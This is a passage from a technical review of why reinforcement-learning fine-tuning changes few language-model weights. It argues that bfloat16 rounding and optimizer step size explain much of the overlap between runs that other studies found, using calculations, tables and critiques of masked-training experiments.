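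The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division, though, because the SGD runs also took smaller steps. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for SGD and $10^{-6}$ for AdamW, but AdamW's division raised its effective learning rate to mostly between 1 and 10, or 10 to 100 times the SGD rate. From these figures, a typical weight would move by $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ per SGD step. Over 270 steps in one direction, it would move by 0.000003 to 0.00003, which is near or below the tolerance and mostly too little to change a bfloat16 weight of 0.01. SGD reached a similar reward at a learning rate of 1, so counting the changed weights in that run would be a fairer test.

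Models trained with AdamW and SGD scored about equally well, although one had roughly 900 times as many visibly changed weights as the other. The number of visibly changed weights evidently depends heavily on the optimizer and its step size, and is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

Fine-tuning with SGD could also help explain why independent runs agree. Under SGD, whether a weight visibly changes depends on the size of its gradient as well as the size of the weight. If mainly the weights with large gradients change, and independent SGD runs agree on them, rounding could not be the whole explanation. *Do We Need Adam?* compares only how many weights changed under each optimizer, so it doesn't test this.

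### Do 32-bit records rule out rounding?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that rounding alone cannot explain the pattern, because their training software keeps 32-bit records. Updates do accumulate, so over a long run a weight of 0.05 can cross a rounding boundary even though no single step would take it there. Miahi and Belilovsky tested how much this matters from one step to the next by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a 32-bit master copy. More than 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights still stayed the same at each step. At their learning rate, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in one direction to cross a boundary, so only a small fraction of weights cross one at any given time.

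That result doesn't fully answer Zhu and colleagues, whose masks compare the beginning of a run with its end. Over a whole run, the master copy lets larger weights visibly change, but there is still a cutoff. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight moves 0.001 if every step goes in the same direction, which is enough to visibly change any weight smaller than 0.5. If the steps go in random directions, it typically moves about 0.00003, which is half a ULP for weights between about 0.008 and 0.016. The median weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 0.0177, so in that case the cutoff would fall near the middle of the distribution. Many small weights would show a change and most large ones would not.

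32-bit records don't imply that training favours certain regions, because the final checkpoint is still in bfloat16, and the size of each base weight determines how far it must move before the change appears in the checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues' formula for this threshold depends on the size of the weight, and they found more small weights among the changed ones than chance would give. Their reply would refute the claim that rounding erases every small update, but the software they describe doesn't work that way.

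### How rounding can make independent runs agree

Because runs from one base model share its small weights, rounding can raise the overlap of their masks above the uniform chance baseline even if they move the weights in completely unrelated ways. A simple illustration shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half the weights are small and change visibly with probability 0.9, while the other half are large and change with probability 0.3, independently in each run. Each run then changes 60% of the weights. The share changed in both runs is

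$$\tfrac12(0.9^2) + \tfrac12(0.3^2) = 0.45,$$

and the share changed in at least one is $0.6 + 0.6 - 0.45 = 0.75$. The Jaccard overlap is $0.45/0.75 = 0.60$, whereas the uniform baseline gives 0.43. Zhu and colleagues observed 0.58 in the query matrix. With five such runs, about 30% of weights would change in all of them, compared with 8% under the uniform baseline. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, so the match is not evidence that rounding caused the observed overlap. It shows only that an overlap of this size doesn't require the runs to share anything beyond their base weights.

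A less arbitrary version uses the weight sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky report for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.026. It assumes that each weight's total movement over a run also follows a bell curve, with the same spread for every weight and no relation between runs. If that movement has a standard deviation of 0.0001, about 60% of the weights change.

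| Size of base weight | Share of weights | Chance of a visible change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0039 | 12% | 96% |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.0078 to 0.0156 | 21% | 76% |
| 0.0156 to 0.031 | 32% | 55% |
| 0.031 to 0.0625 | 22% | 23% |
| Above 0.0625 | 2% | 2% |

Two such runs would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.55, close to the 0.58 observed in the query matrix. In the output matrix, where the five checkpoints changed about 54% of the weights, the same method gives about 0.53, compared with an observed 0.55. In both matrices, rounding would account for more than three quarters of the overlap beyond what uniformly random changes would produce.

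These estimates are rough because they use weight sizes from the whole of a related model, rather than from block 13 of the model Zhu and colleagues studied, and assume that every weight tends to move equally far. The overlap would be lower if some weights moved much further than others and these weights differed from run to run, while the masks would be identical if every weight moved exactly the same distance. The calculation makes rounding a serious candidate for explaining most of the agreement, but the actual checkpoints are needed to determine how much it explains.

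The magnitude-matched baseline, which groups base weights of similar size, makes that test possible. If group $g$ contains a share $f_g$ of the weights, and the two runs changed shares $p_g$ and $q_g$ of it, the expected overlap is

$$J_{\text{matched}} = \frac{\sum_g f_g\,p_g q_g}{\sum_g f_g\,(p_g + q_g - p_g q_g)}.$$

With a single group, this calculation reduces to the uniform baseline that Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used. The natural groups are the ranges between neighbouring powers of two, because all weights in a range have the same ULP and rounding affects them almost identically. The calculation needs only the base model and the fine-tuned checkpoints, and the five checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues compared are public.

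Overlap well above this size-matched baseline would mean that something besides weight size makes the runs agree. Overlap equal to the baseline would be harder to interpret, because matching on size removes the effect of rounding but also any separate tendency training might have to move small weights further. The 32-bit master weights could separate these two effects, since they show how far each weight moved before rounding. If small and large weights moved equally far in the master copies, any tendency for small weights to change more often in the bfloat16 files would come from rounding.

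## Whether the pretrained model's structure steers the updates

The Three-Gate Theory of Zhu and colleagues is the most detailed account of what, besides rounding, could make independent runs agree. According to the theory, each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's outputs only slightly, the structure of the pretrained weights determines where that step goes, and bfloat16 rounding then hides the smallest movements. The claim that the pretrained model steers training depends on the first two parts.

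### From a limit on outputs to a limit on weights

Zhu and colleagues measure the change in outputs with the KL divergence. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before a step, and $\pi_{\theta^+}$ the probability after it, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta^+}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\theta^+}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

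The KL divergence between two models is zero when they give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Researchers have treated a step of reinforcement learning as fitting the model to a target that multiplies each answer's current probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They proved that, for small steps, the model moves no further in KL than roughly the distance between the target and the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such limit, since its example answers may be far from anything the model would write.

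The next step of the argument turns this into a limit on the weights. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures curvature, or how strongly the outputs respond to movement in each direction of weight space. If the KL of a step is at most $K$, and the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction the step uses, then approximately

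$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}.$$

Suppose $K$ is 0.00005. A step can then be at most 0.001 long in a direction with curvature 100, but up to 0.1 long in a direction with curvature 0.01. Zhu and colleagues expect updates to end up in flat directions because a model with a fixed KL limit can move much further in them. But the gradient and the optimizer determine the update's direction, and nothing in the bound steers it toward flat directions. The bound is also weakest where the theory places the updates, because $\mu$ is the lowest curvature among the directions used, and a very small $\mu$ permits a very long step.

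A second bound concerns the main directions of a pretrained matrix $W_0$. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values, and let $\Theta$ stand for the angles between its top $k$ singular directions before and after the step. These angles satisfy

$$\lVert \sin\Theta \rVert_2 \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\gamma_k} \le \frac{\sqrt{2\delta_W/\mu_W}}{\gamma_k}.$$

Here $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of the update, $\gamma_k = \sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}$ is the gap below the $k$-th singular value, $\delta_W$ is this matrix's KL budget, and $\mu_W$ is the lowest curvature for the changes made to it. The inequality holds for both input and output directions. If the gap is 0.05 and the update's largest singular value is 0.01, the sine is at most 0.2, so the top directions turn by at most about 12 degrees. No singular value can change by more than 0.01.

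Both bounds limit the size of an update but don't determine which coordinates change, so the claim about where the changes go needs experimental evidence. Shuffling the entries of $\Delta$ at random would not change its length. The first inequality in the rotation bound holds for an update from any training method, including SFT, and even for random noise. Both bounds also cover only a single step, so the limits add up over a run of hundreds or thousands of steps.

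### Removing the KL penalty

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether an explicit KL penalty explains why so few weights visibly change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO and found that 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They concluded that the penalty has little effect on update sparsity.

Zhu and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning limits each step even without the penalty, because it trains on the model's own answers and clips changes in token probabilities. In their DAPO run, which had no penalty, the KL divergence rose steadily rather than uncontrollably. They also prove that if clipping keeps every token's probability ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, the KL is at most the answer length times $\max\{-\log(1-\varepsilon), \log(1+\varepsilon)\}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 1,000 tokens, this bound is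 223, far too loose to constrain an ordinary step. They state that the bound tightens to order $\varepsilon^2$ for small steps, but that assumes the steps are already small. Ratios can also leave the range, because clipping only removes the incentive to push them further out.

The ablation rules out the explicit penalty as the main cause, but it does not rule out these other limits. SimPO is a harder case for the theory. It has no reference model and trains on fixed answer pairs, yet Mukherjee and colleagues, using a generous tolerance, counted 86.5% of the weights in a SimPO checkpoint as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also found little rotation in a SimPO checkpoint and took this as support for a common KL-anchored process, although SimPO has no KL term.

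A low learning rate could be a simpler explanation for the small updates, because it keeps Adam's steps small whatever the objective, even without the KL limit. Runwal and colleagues found that the total distance reinforcement learning moved the weights differed by less than 20% between a base model and its mid-trained version, which is what we would expect if optimizer settings mostly determine that distance. Comparing SFT and RLVR at the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps would show whether sampling from the model also limits the updates.

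### Small rotations and small updates

To test whether reinforcement learning preserves the structure of the pretrained weights, Zhu and colleagues measured the angles between the top singular directions before and after training. They also measured spectral drift, the overall change in the singular values:

$$\frac{\lVert \sigma(W_{\text{final}}) - \sigma(W_0) \rVert}{\lVert \sigma(W_0) \rVert},$$

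where $\sigma(W)$ is the list of singular values of $W$. They compared SFT and RLVR stages in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 pipeline and in the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind the five public checkpoints. A third comparison used two models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base and matched on mathematics performance. RLVR rotated the main directions only slightly and left the singular values almost unchanged, while SFT produced much larger rotation and drift.

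These results fit the theory, but they would also follow if SFT moved the weights further. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average update size of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for SFT, which is nearly 250 times as large. Matching the 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics performance doesn't rule out this explanation, because the SFT recipe used a learning rate fifty times higher than the reinforcement learning recipe.

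*GRRR* covers 29 training stages in 12 post-training pipelines. For each stage, it reports the size of the update relative to the weights and the largest shift in any singular value, as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value. Together, these allow a rough correction for update size. The table shows six of the pipelines. Each reinforcement learning stage started from the SFT model, and the OLMo-3 stage also included DPO.

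| Base model | SFT update size | Largest shift, SFT | RL update size | Largest shift, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2% | 7.92% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 29.0% | 8.63% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 24.8% | 5.05% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| MiMo-7B | 18.9% | 1.60% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 3.0% | 0.24% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.9% | 0.08% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

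Dividing the shift in the singular values by the size of the update gives a ratio of about 0.1 for five of the six reinforcement learning stages and 0.04 for the other. The ratio for SFT is 0.04 to 0.08 in the bottom three rows, so SFT disturbed the singular values there no more than reinforcement learning did, relative to the size of the update. In the top three rows the SFT ratio is 0.2 to 0.4, and update size alone may not explain the larger shifts there. The reinforcement learning shifts are so small that rounding in the published figures makes these ratios rough, but most of the difference in drift between SFT and reinforcement learning clearly comes from the size of the updates.

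*GRRR* finds no clean division between SFT and reinforcement learning. In every stage, the singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. However, a few large singular values dominate this measure, so it can stay high even if the smaller ones change. *GRRR* also splits each update into three parts, which is more informative. The first part changes the strength of the existing singular directions, the second remixes them, and the third lies outside them. The first, called the diagonal part, made up at most 1.1% of the squared size of the update in 9 of 11 SFT stages and in nearly all the reinforcement learning stages. It made up 15% and 20% in the other two SFT stages, which trained heavily on a stronger model's answers.

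If a square matrix has 4,096 singular directions, the diagonal contains 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries in the transformed update, so random noise would put about 0.02% of its squared size there. Reinforcement learning updates are mostly near that level, so their tiny diagonal part isn't evidence that training avoids changing the singular values.

The ablations in *GRRR* suggest that the diagonal part matters little for performance. Removing it left the model within 4.3 points of its full mathematics score in 24 of the 25 stages that had improved the score. The exception was the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which lost 20.3 points. In the Qwen3-8B SFT run, where the diagonal part was 15% of the update, removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random component of the same size lowered it by 15.2. Preserving the spectrum therefore seems to be common in successful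 post-training, including SFT.

*GRRR* reports a result that would be strong evidence for steering if it held up. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the SFT and reinforcement learning updates had a cosine similarity of 0.98 and were nearly the same size, about 8% that of the weights. *GRRR* concludes that the base model and data determine the direction of the update once training budgets match. However, it lists the starting model as Qwen3-14B, whereas Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base. For a web-research agent, the mismatch is reversed: *GRRR* lists a base model and Zhu and colleagues list a post-trained one. *GRRR* again reports an 8% update there, more than ten times larger than any ordinary reinforcement learning update in its table. Subtracting the wrong starting model would explain both results, because the measured update would mostly be the difference between Qwen3's base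 and post-trained versions. The 0.98 is therefore probably an error, though nobody has checked.

The other seven pairs of separately trained updates had cosines between 0.003 and 0.146 in the part of the update that remixes singular directions. All were above chance, so the updates had some shared influence, from the base model or from the mathematics tasks that many of the runs had in common. Among pairs in which both runs used reinforcement learning, the highest cosine was 0.037, so less than 0.2% of one update's squared size lay along the other.

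### Measuring curvature directly

Zhu and colleagues describe RLVR as taking a low-curvature route and SFT as crossing high-curvature directions. They did not measure curvature because they considered that it required too much computation for models that write long answers. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured it on about 51,000 tokens of web text, chat, mathematics and code. The method computes how strongly the next-token probabilities change as the weights move along an update, then divides that by the change for random updates of the same size from the same starting model.

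Movement along the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) updates of Olmo-3-7B had about 5 times the effect of random movement, while movement along reinforcement learning updates had about 400 to 1,500 times the effect. Part of this difference comes from the size of the updates, because the ratio falls as SFT moves the model further from its starting point. But at equal distances, the ratio for the released reinforcement learning updates was still 1.2 to 4.5 times as high as in a controlled SFT run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

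Reinforcement learning can use high-curvature directions and still stay close to the starting model's behaviour if it moves the weights only a little. The Olmo-3 SFT updates moved the weights by about 15%, while reinforcement learning from the base model moved them by about 0.1%. If random movement has the same effect at both starting points, the quadratic approximation implies that SFT changes the outputs more than a hundred times as much in total, even though each unit of its movement changes them less. These measurements don't show that reinforcement learning uses the highest-curvature directions, because they compare its updates with random directions, which is a low standard, and use general text instead of the model's own answers. But they make it hard to argue that RLVR differs from SFT by moving in lower-curvature directions.

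Curvature can also help predict which individual weights stay still. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) writes the expected gradient on weight $i$ as

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}[a\,h_i],$$

where $h_i$ is the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight and $a$ is the training signal, such as a reward score. The diagonal Fisher entry is $F_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

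$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,\sqrt{F_i}.$$

A weight that barely affects the outputs therefore has a small expected gradient. Unlike the bounds in the Three-Gate Theory, this bound applies to individual weights, and it suggests that such weights should change least. But it covers only one step and gives only an upper limit on the gradient, whose size Adam largely cancels when scaling the update.

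Shiromani measured whether updates are concentrated in high-curvature weights, using a ratio that equals 1 when the changes are unrelated to curvature within each weight matrix. The ratio was 1.1 to 1.6 for reinforcement learning from the base model and 1.2 to 1.3 for SFT, so both methods changed high-curvature weights slightly more than expected by chance. This preference may partly reflect storage, since setting more of the small changes to zero raised the ratio in two DPO updates.

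How the weights' changes combined also mattered much more than which weights changed. For updates from base-model reinforcement learning, randomizing the sign of each weight's change while keeping its size reduced the curvature along the updates by a factor of roughly 350 to 1,200. A change mask discards those signs, so it omits most of what makes these updates affect the outputs.

### Principal weights are often large weights

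Zhu and colleagues used principal weights instead of curvature. They approximated each pretrained matrix using its top $k$ singular directions, then made a mask of the entries with the largest absolute values in the approximation. They cite perturbation experiments in which changing these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance. They also made a second mask of the entries with the smallest absolute values in the original matrix.

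For each mask, Zhu and colleagues calculated what share of the weights changed by RLVR fell inside it. If the changes were spread at random, this would equal the share of all weights that the mask covers. The changes overlapped less than chance with principal weights and more than chance with small weights. A weight can be both principal and small, because the singular directions left out of the approximation may nearly cancel a large entry in it. When they excluded these weights, the overlap with the remaining principal weights fell considerably further.

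That further drop could reflect stronger avoidance of principal weights, but rounding would also be expected to produce it. Excluding the small weights, where changes are easiest to see, left mostly large ones. The mask also became smaller, which lowers the overlap expected by chance.

The masks that Zhu and colleagues built for a later training experiment allow an estimate of this effect. The mask sizes imply that about 48% of the principal half of the weights were also small, compared with 69% of the other half. Suppose small weights visibly change 80% of the time and large ones 30% of the time, whether or not they are principal. The principal half would then contain about 46% of the changes, below the 50% expected by chance. The principal weights that are not small make up 26% of all weights but would contain only 13% of the changes. The probabilities of 80% and 30% are invented, but they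 produce the full observed pattern without any steering. Testing whether principal weights matter in their own right would require comparing them with other weights of the same size.

The matching claim that SFT targets principal weights is hard to test with change masks, because SFT changes so many weights. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model it changed 97.2% of them, so any mask covering half the weights must contain between 48.6% and 51.4% of the changes.

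### Rotating and reordering attention heads

The most direct way to test whether the pretrained model's structure steers the updates is to change the base weights without changing what the model computes. Zhu and colleagues did this with two interventions in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base.

The first rotates the channels within each attention head. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, so that $RR^\top = I$. Rotating the value matrix turns a head's result $c$ into $cR$, and rotating the output matrix $W_O$ to match cancels the effect:

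$$(cR)(W_O R)^\top = c\,RR^\top W_O^\top = c\,W_O^\top.$$

The second intervention reorders the heads, moving each key head and value head together with the query heads that share them, and rearranges the columns of the output matrix to match. Layer 20 received both interventions, while layer 25 received only the rotation.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the altered model and compared its change mask with that of an ordinary run, using a second ordinary run as the control. In the altered layers, 20 and 25, the overlap with the ordinary run fell to about chance. It stayed high in the other layers, so the intervention had not disrupted training as a whole. They call the overlap in the altered layers random in the main text and below random in an appendix. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained model causes the agreement between runs.

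The experiment shows that agreement depends on the specific values of the base weights. If training favoured fixed positions in a matrix because of the architecture or the software, the overlap would have survived the orthogonal rotation. But the rotation preserves the geometry that the theory relies on. The singular values of the value and output matrices, and the gaps between them, stay the same. Every low-curvature direction still exists, but in different coordinates. If these directions steered training, the altered run could make the same update in rotated form, and a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would miss it.

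Rounding also predicts the collapse, because rotation changes which weights are small. Take two channels with weights of 0.001 and 0.05. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives weights of about 0.036 and 0.035. A movement of 0.000004 would have visibly changed the smaller original weight, but both new weights need to move about 0.00012. Rotating a whole head changes the sizes of its weights in the same way, so two runs no longer start with small weights in the same places.

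Reordering the heads is even less informative. If head 3 moves to the position of head 7, a mask comparison pairs weights from different heads, and the overlap falls even if training changes the same weights in each head. Undoing the permutation before comparing the masks would show whether relabelling caused the collapse, but it wouldn't distinguish steering from rounding. Adam and rounding both treat each weight individually, so reordering the weights only reorders the result, and the overlap should return under either explanation.

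Comparing only weights of equal size would separate the effect of rounding from other causes, because rounding alone would produce no agreement among these weights for a rotation to remove. If ordinary runs overlap more than chance on these weights and the overlap disappears after the rotation, something besides weight size must be involved. A further test is to rotate the altered run's update back, using 32-bit weights, and measure its cosine similarity with the ordinary update. If curvature steers the updates, the similarity should be close to that between two ordinary runs.

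Rounding and a preference for low curvature would predict opposite effects from rescaling the weights. Halving the weights of some value channels and doubling the matching columns of the output matrix leaves the function unchanged and introduces no rounding error. Rounding predicts more visible changes in the halved weights, because they need to move only half as far for a change to show. A preference for low curvature predicts fewer, because each movement in those weights now has twice the effect on the layer's output, which makes the curvature four times higher.

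## What happens when only selected weights may change

Learning may not depend on the weights that independent runs consistently change. Researchers test this by training only some weights and freezing the rest. If the run still succeeds, the trained weights were sufficient. Testing whether they were also necessary requires training other weights instead and comparing the results.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

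Mukherjee and colleagues ran full fine-tuning once and made a mask of the weights that had changed by the end. They then repeated the run from the base weights with the same data, settings and number of updates. At each step they multiplied the gradient by the mask, so weights outside it stayed the same.

| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with the same final value in both runs | 94.0% | 90.5% |
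| Average score, full training | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Average score, masked training | 41.9 | 72.2 |

They conclude that the other weights play little role in the optimization, and that training the subnetwork alone produces nearly the same weights and scores as full fine-tuning.

Much of the agreement between the weights is automatic, because a weight outside the mask was frozen in one run and showed no change in the other. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the size of these masks, but the public Tulu DPO and PRIME checkpoints changed 18.6% and 23.0% of weights. With masks of that size, the base model would already match the fully trained one in 81% of weights for DPO and 77% for PRIME. Inside the masks, about a third of the DPO weights and two fifths of the PRIME weights would have ended at different values in the two runs.

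The match rises to 100% at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but this is a loose test because both runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. At that rate, a weight moves by $10^{-4}$ only after about 200 typical steps in the same direction.

The higher scores after masked training are weak evidence that freezing helps. The PRIME scores come from 500 mathematics problems, so a 2.4-point gain amounts to 12 problems, and each score has a sampling error of about 2 points. The largest DPO gain, from 21.3 to 24.8, was on a five-option logic test where guessing would score about 20.

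Rounding makes the result almost inevitable. A weight that never crosses a rounding boundary has the same bfloat16 value whether or not it is frozen, so freezing it doesn't affect the model's outputs. Adam also scales each weight's step separately, so removing some gradients doesn't change the steps for other weights. The runs with and without freezing can diverge only through smaller effects, such as weights that changed and then changed back, changes below the tolerance, gradient clipping, and randomness in sampling or computation.

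The mask also comes from the run it is meant to reproduce, so the test doesn't show that a mask from another run would work. Two DPO runs with different seeds shared only about 60% of their changed weights. The test also lacks a control that trains an equally large random set of weights.

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) adds that control to tests of on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal for each token. The masks again came from a full run of the same method. The table gives each run's peak accuracy.

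| Weights trained | R1-Qwen, reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL, geometry |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.52% | 55.72% |
| Those that changed in the full run | 35.10% | 54.24% |
| Random, same number | 32.92% | 52.30% |

The learned masks beat the random ones by about 2 points in both models, which suggests that the choice of weights matters. But using the same training settings for all runs puts a random mask at a disadvantage. If 20% of weights change visibly in full training, a random mask of that size contains only a fifth of them. Most of the weights in the mask would need to move further before the change survived rounding.

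### Masks built from the base weights

Zhu and colleagues chose masks before training, using only the base weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One mask contained the principal weights, which are the largest entries after low-rank approximation. A second contained all the other weights, and a third contained the smallest weights. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

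| Weights allowed to change | Share of weights | 320 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.44 | 58.59 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.82 | 55.44 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.40 | 56.90 |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.69 | 57.77 |
| Non-principal or small | 74.0% | 56.24 | 58.37 |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.34 | 56.89 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest scores and the slowest rise in KL divergence from the base model. Zhu and colleagues tracked this divergence to see how closely each run followed full training, and found that the run training only non-principal or small weights followed it best. They conclude that their theory identifies which weights RLVR needs, and that one can freeze the large principal weights with little loss.

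The comparison with the random mask only slightly supports this conclusion. The gap is 0.9 points at 320 steps and 1.5 at 500, with one run per mask. Nearly all of the gap at 500 steps comes from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the scores were 40.3 and 34.7. The two runs were within 0.4 points on each of the other three benchmarks, and at 320 steps they were within 0.3 points on AIME24 as well. Zhu and colleagues averaged 64 answers per AIME problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

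The random mask is also too large to be a control for the principal one, since it trained 74% of the weights instead of 50%. It is fairer to compare the principal and non-principal halves. Training the principal half gave scores about 1.5 points lower at both 320 and 500 steps. This difference is more consistent, but it also comes from single runs, and the results at the two lengths are unlikely to be independent.

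Rounding could also produce this result. The principal half contains fewer small weights, so at the same learning rate fewer of its changes would survive rounding to bfloat16. The model would move away from its starting point more slowly, which matches the KL curve. Training the principal half again at a higher learning rate would test whether training these weights gives worse results or only takes longer.

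### Random masks of 1% or less

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights and froze the rest. They chose the weights before training, drawing the same share from every weight tensor. They used GRPO without a KL penalty for 100 or 150 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics, and the instruction-tuned 0.5B model on sorting a growing list of names over two turns.

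Nearly all of the 20 random masks tested at this size matched or beat full fine-tuning. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, meaning that about 1% of the weights in one were also in the other. This low overlap comes from selecting weights at random at this density, not from training. The finding is that fine-tuning worked with nearly all of these sets even though they shared so few weights.

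They then reduced the number of trainable weights, using five masks at each size. The last column of the table gives the learning rate calculated to make up for training fewer weights, as explained below.

| Share trained | Weights trained in the 1.5B model | Result | Learning rate used | Rate to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 billion | Baseline | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 15 million | Close to baseline or better | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
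| 0.5% | 7.7 million | Close to baseline or better | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | Close to baseline or better | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.05% | 770,000 | Close to baseline or better | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | Sharply worse | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 15,000 | Collapse | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Adewuyi and colleagues describe the need for higher learning rates as a puzzle, but a rough calculation explains most of it. Suppose Adam moves every weight by about $\eta$ in the direction that improves the objective. If $g_i$ is the gradient on weight $i$, one step improves the objective by roughly $\eta \sum_i |g_i|$. A random set $S$ containing a share $p$ of the weights gives

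$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i| \approx p\,\eta \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Dividing the learning rate by $p$ restores the original progress. Adewuyi and colleagues chose rates within a factor of two of this prediction down to 0.05% of the weights, but well below it at the subset sizes where training fails. The approximation assumes small steps, and at 0.01% full compensation would need steps of 0.01, more than half the median weight magnitude in this model.

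The higher learning rate also removes most of the effect of rounding. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the change from one typical step survives rounding for any weight smaller than about 0.026, which covers more than half of the weights. At 0.000001, it survives only for weights smaller than about 0.00026. So large weights, which rarely show a change in ordinary runs, can contribute to learning when the steps are big enough.

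This helps explain why random masks did worse in the other two studies, which did not adjust the learning rate. By the same calculation, 500 steps with the random 74% mask of Zhu and colleagues should make about as much progress as 370 steps of full training. Interpolating between their two full-training scores gives 57.8 at 370 steps, compared with 56.9 for the random mask. Slower progress would therefore account for about half of the gap between the random mask and full training, and variation between runs could account for the rest.

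Adewuyi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They argue that the model's outputs respond strongly to only a few directions in weight space, each spread over many weights. A random sample of weights would then contain a piece of every important direction, and training could use those pieces to produce nearly any useful change. They estimated that the gradients from 150 steps of one run had an effective rank of about 44.

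That argument makes it plausible that random masks work, but it doesn't predict when they fail. It implies that somewhat more than 44 trainable weights should be enough, yet performance in the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell sharply at about 49,000. The estimate of 44 also comes from one small task, and a rank measured from 150 gradients cannot exceed 150.

The experiments are also limited to small models and short runs. Adewuyi and colleagues list only one learning rate for full training but searched for the best one for masked training, so a better-tuned baseline might be harder to match. Masked runs also collapsed more often. The researchers suspect that random masks make models forget more of their earlier skills, because such masks include principal weights, but they didn't test this.

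Still, the result shows that weights can change in every run without being necessary for learning, although the word "subnetwork" tends to imply both. Training only a random 1% of the weights freezes about 99% of those that ordinary runs consistently change, and the model still learns the task. Full training changes these recurring weights because it is free to and because a small step is enough to change them visibly. When they are frozen, the model can learn the task by changing other weights. A stricter test would freeze every recurring weight and train only the others, at a learning rate tuned for them.

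### Which layers affect behaviour

Random masks spread the trainable weights over the whole network. Adewuyi and colleagues found that this worked better than putting the same number of trainable weights (1% of the model) in only the first or last layer. The layers may therefore differ in importance even if individual weights are interchangeable.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by exchanging layers between two trained models. Both had 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, and both were trained from the same SFT checkpoint to write competition programs. One was rewarded when its programs passed the tests with small inputs, while the other's programs had to pass every test. On hard problems, the first model's programs more often ran out of time or memory, and the second model's more often gave wrong answers. The two models solved about the same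 number of problems.

Each layer from 2 to 63 (counting from 0) contained close to 1/64 of the total squared difference between the two models' weights, and the first two layers contained much less. The differences were also high-rank, with the ten largest singular values accounting for 10% to 19% of the squared difference within a layer.

The behavioural difference was much more concentrated. Exchanging the first 16 or last 16 layers changed the number of timeouts by fewer than 6 compared with the original models. Exchanging the middle 32 layers reproduced the whole shift between timeouts and wrong answers, or slightly more, and exchanging only layers 24 to 31 reproduced about half of the shift. The stitched models still solved between 32.8% and 37.4% of the hard problems, so the exchange had not simply broken them.

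A count of changed weights in each layer would not have shown this, perhaps partly because two separate runs accumulate unrelated differences everywhere, which add to the squared difference without affecting the behaviour. The experiment compares two models after reinforcement learning, not a base model with its fine-tuned version, so anything both runs learned in the outer layers would be the same in both and would not show up when the layers were exchanged. The result therefore locates one trade-off in the middle of the network, and other skills may depend on different layers. It also suggests that the first and last layers were weak baselines for the random masks, and that a middle layer would have been a stronger one.

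### LoRA and PiSSA

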